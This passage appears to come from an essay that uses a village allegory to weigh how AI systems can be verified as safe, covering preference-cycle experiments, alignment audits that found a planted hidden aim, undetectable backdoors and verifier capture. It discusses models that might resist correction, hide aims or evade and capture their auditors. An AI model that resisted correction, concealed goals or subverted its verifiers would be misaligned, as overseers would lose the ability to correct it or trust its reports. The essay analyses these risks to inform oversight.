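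The first experiment tested whether models step back when they need to change their approach. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to solve quadratic equations, starting with factoring, in cases where they would need to switch to the quadratic formula. The researchers interrupted at intervals to ask whether the model should change its approach. A model that steps back at the ideal moment would say yes exactly when it switches. GPT-4's answers shifted towards yes just before the switch, while GPT-3.5-turbo's showed no such pattern. The results depended a lot on how the researchers phrased the question, and they had no good way to choose between phrasings.

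In the next experiment, four models repeatedly chose between three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no version of GPT-4 was consistently best, and none of them reliably settled on the best lever.

The last experiment is the most relevant to capture. The models compared pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and the researchers looked for cycles in their preferences, like the village's earlier cycle between a well, a road and a school. They then asked each model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove a cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them, under all six phrasings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

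Lucassen and colleagues see two ways to read this. More capable models may be approaching preferences that are both stable and open to correction, or they may come to resist correction once the last inconsistencies are gone. The experiment can't distinguish these, because we can learn little about a preference for staying under human control from a preference about playing cards. A model's statement that it would remove a cycle is also weaker evidence than watching it rewrite itself.

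These models are now several generations old, and later work has come closer to the real question without reaching it. *Model vs. User* (2026) measures how far a model's value-alignment score moves, on average, from one turn of a conversation to the next, so a lower figure means a steadier score. Without steering towards particular values, the figure was 0.89 to 1.05 for a Qwen model and 0.40 to 0.48 for a small Llama model. One steering method lowered the Llama model's figure to between 0.13 and 0.20, in the conditions where it had also made the model's text collapse. A village that chose its system by steadiness alone would therefore have chosen a model that no longer produced usable text.

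Conversations are also much shorter than the time a guard has to last. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites evidence that alignment can shift over a limited series of updates, and says that what happens over a longer series is still an open question.

### Looking inside

If a model can keep behaving well indefinitely, it makes sense to examine what is happening inside it. Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity to try to work out what the model is computing. An alignment audit combines such methods with interviews and a study of the training data to find out whether a model has aims that its developers didn't intend.

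Audits can find hidden aims. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to have one, and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the aim was. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only interact with the model from outside, did not. This is good evidence that access matters, so a preference-learning process that lets a new participant keep its internals private gives up some of its best methods for finding hidden aims.

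It is much weaker evidence that an audit would catch a newcomer who was trying to evade it. Suppose, generously, that an audit finds a hidden aim three times in four and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is none. If the village thought there was a 10 percent chance that the newcomer had such an aim, a clean audit should lower this to about 3 percent. A second audit with the same methods might barely lower it further, because it would probably miss whatever the first one missed. The three in four is also a guess based on one planted aim in one model, and nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive superhuman agents to measure the true rate on.

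An audit can find something suspicious more easily than it can establish that nothing is there. Cryptographers have shown that someone who trains a model can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will detect. An audit also examines the system only as it is now. If Gillen is right that a system may discover new goals after years of working on large projects, the goals that matter may not exist yet when the auditors look.

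The village could ask the system to report on itself, since it has better access to its own workings than anyone else. An honest system would help a lot, but honesty is part of what the village is trying to check. Even an honest system may not know how it works. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* argues that a self-improving AI would need a complete description of how it functions, and that optimization stalls when the AI's model of itself is too coarse to predict its behaviour.

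### Who checks the verifier

Proofs, tests and audits all need someone to carry them out. If the verifier is part of the process, the newcomer can try to capture it too, and a captured verifier is worse than none because the households will trust its reports. A second verifier appointed to check the first would itself need checking, and so would any verifier added after it.

A verifier can also go wrong without anyone tampering with it. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) uses Löb's theorem to describe a hazard for systems that trust their own verification. Such a system accepts any claim that it concludes would be correct if accepted. The newcomer might propose a change to the voting rule that is safe only if everybody cooperates, and everybody will cooperate if the verifier certifies the change as safe. A verifier that reasoned this way would certify her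 proposal, even though it had an equally good reason to reject it.

One reply to the regress is to use verifiers from outside the process, such as people from another village. They have less to gain from the fund, and she has had less time to influence them. But if their approval decides what happens to the fund, they are part of the process for her purposes. Several different verifiers would be harder to capture than one, unless they share the weaknesses that make guardians fail together.

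A better reply is that the regress can end if each verifier is simpler than what it checks. A short program that follows fixed rules can check a proof that may have taken a genius to find. Moser and colleagues, for instance, published their three main theorems in a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, can verify. Such a program has no opinions and doesn't get tired, so the newcomer's charm won't work on it. Soares and Fallenstein warn against letting a highly intelligent system design safeguards if it has an incentive to deceive people. With a reliable proof checker, the village could accept some help even from a system like that, because the village could reject any proof that failed the check. The households would still have to trust the checker and the computer it runs on, but careful people can examine a short program line by line before the newcomer arrives.

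This works only for claims that someone can state precisely and prove. The checker could confirm that no sequence of approved changes gives one agent more than a tenth of the votes. It couldn't confirm that the newcomer's arguments for a casino were honest, because recognising skilled manipulation seems to take about as much sophistication as producing it, which would rule out a simpler verifier. It also couldn't establish whether an agent's share of the votes was the right thing to limit. The households would have to decide that in discussions that the newcomer can join.
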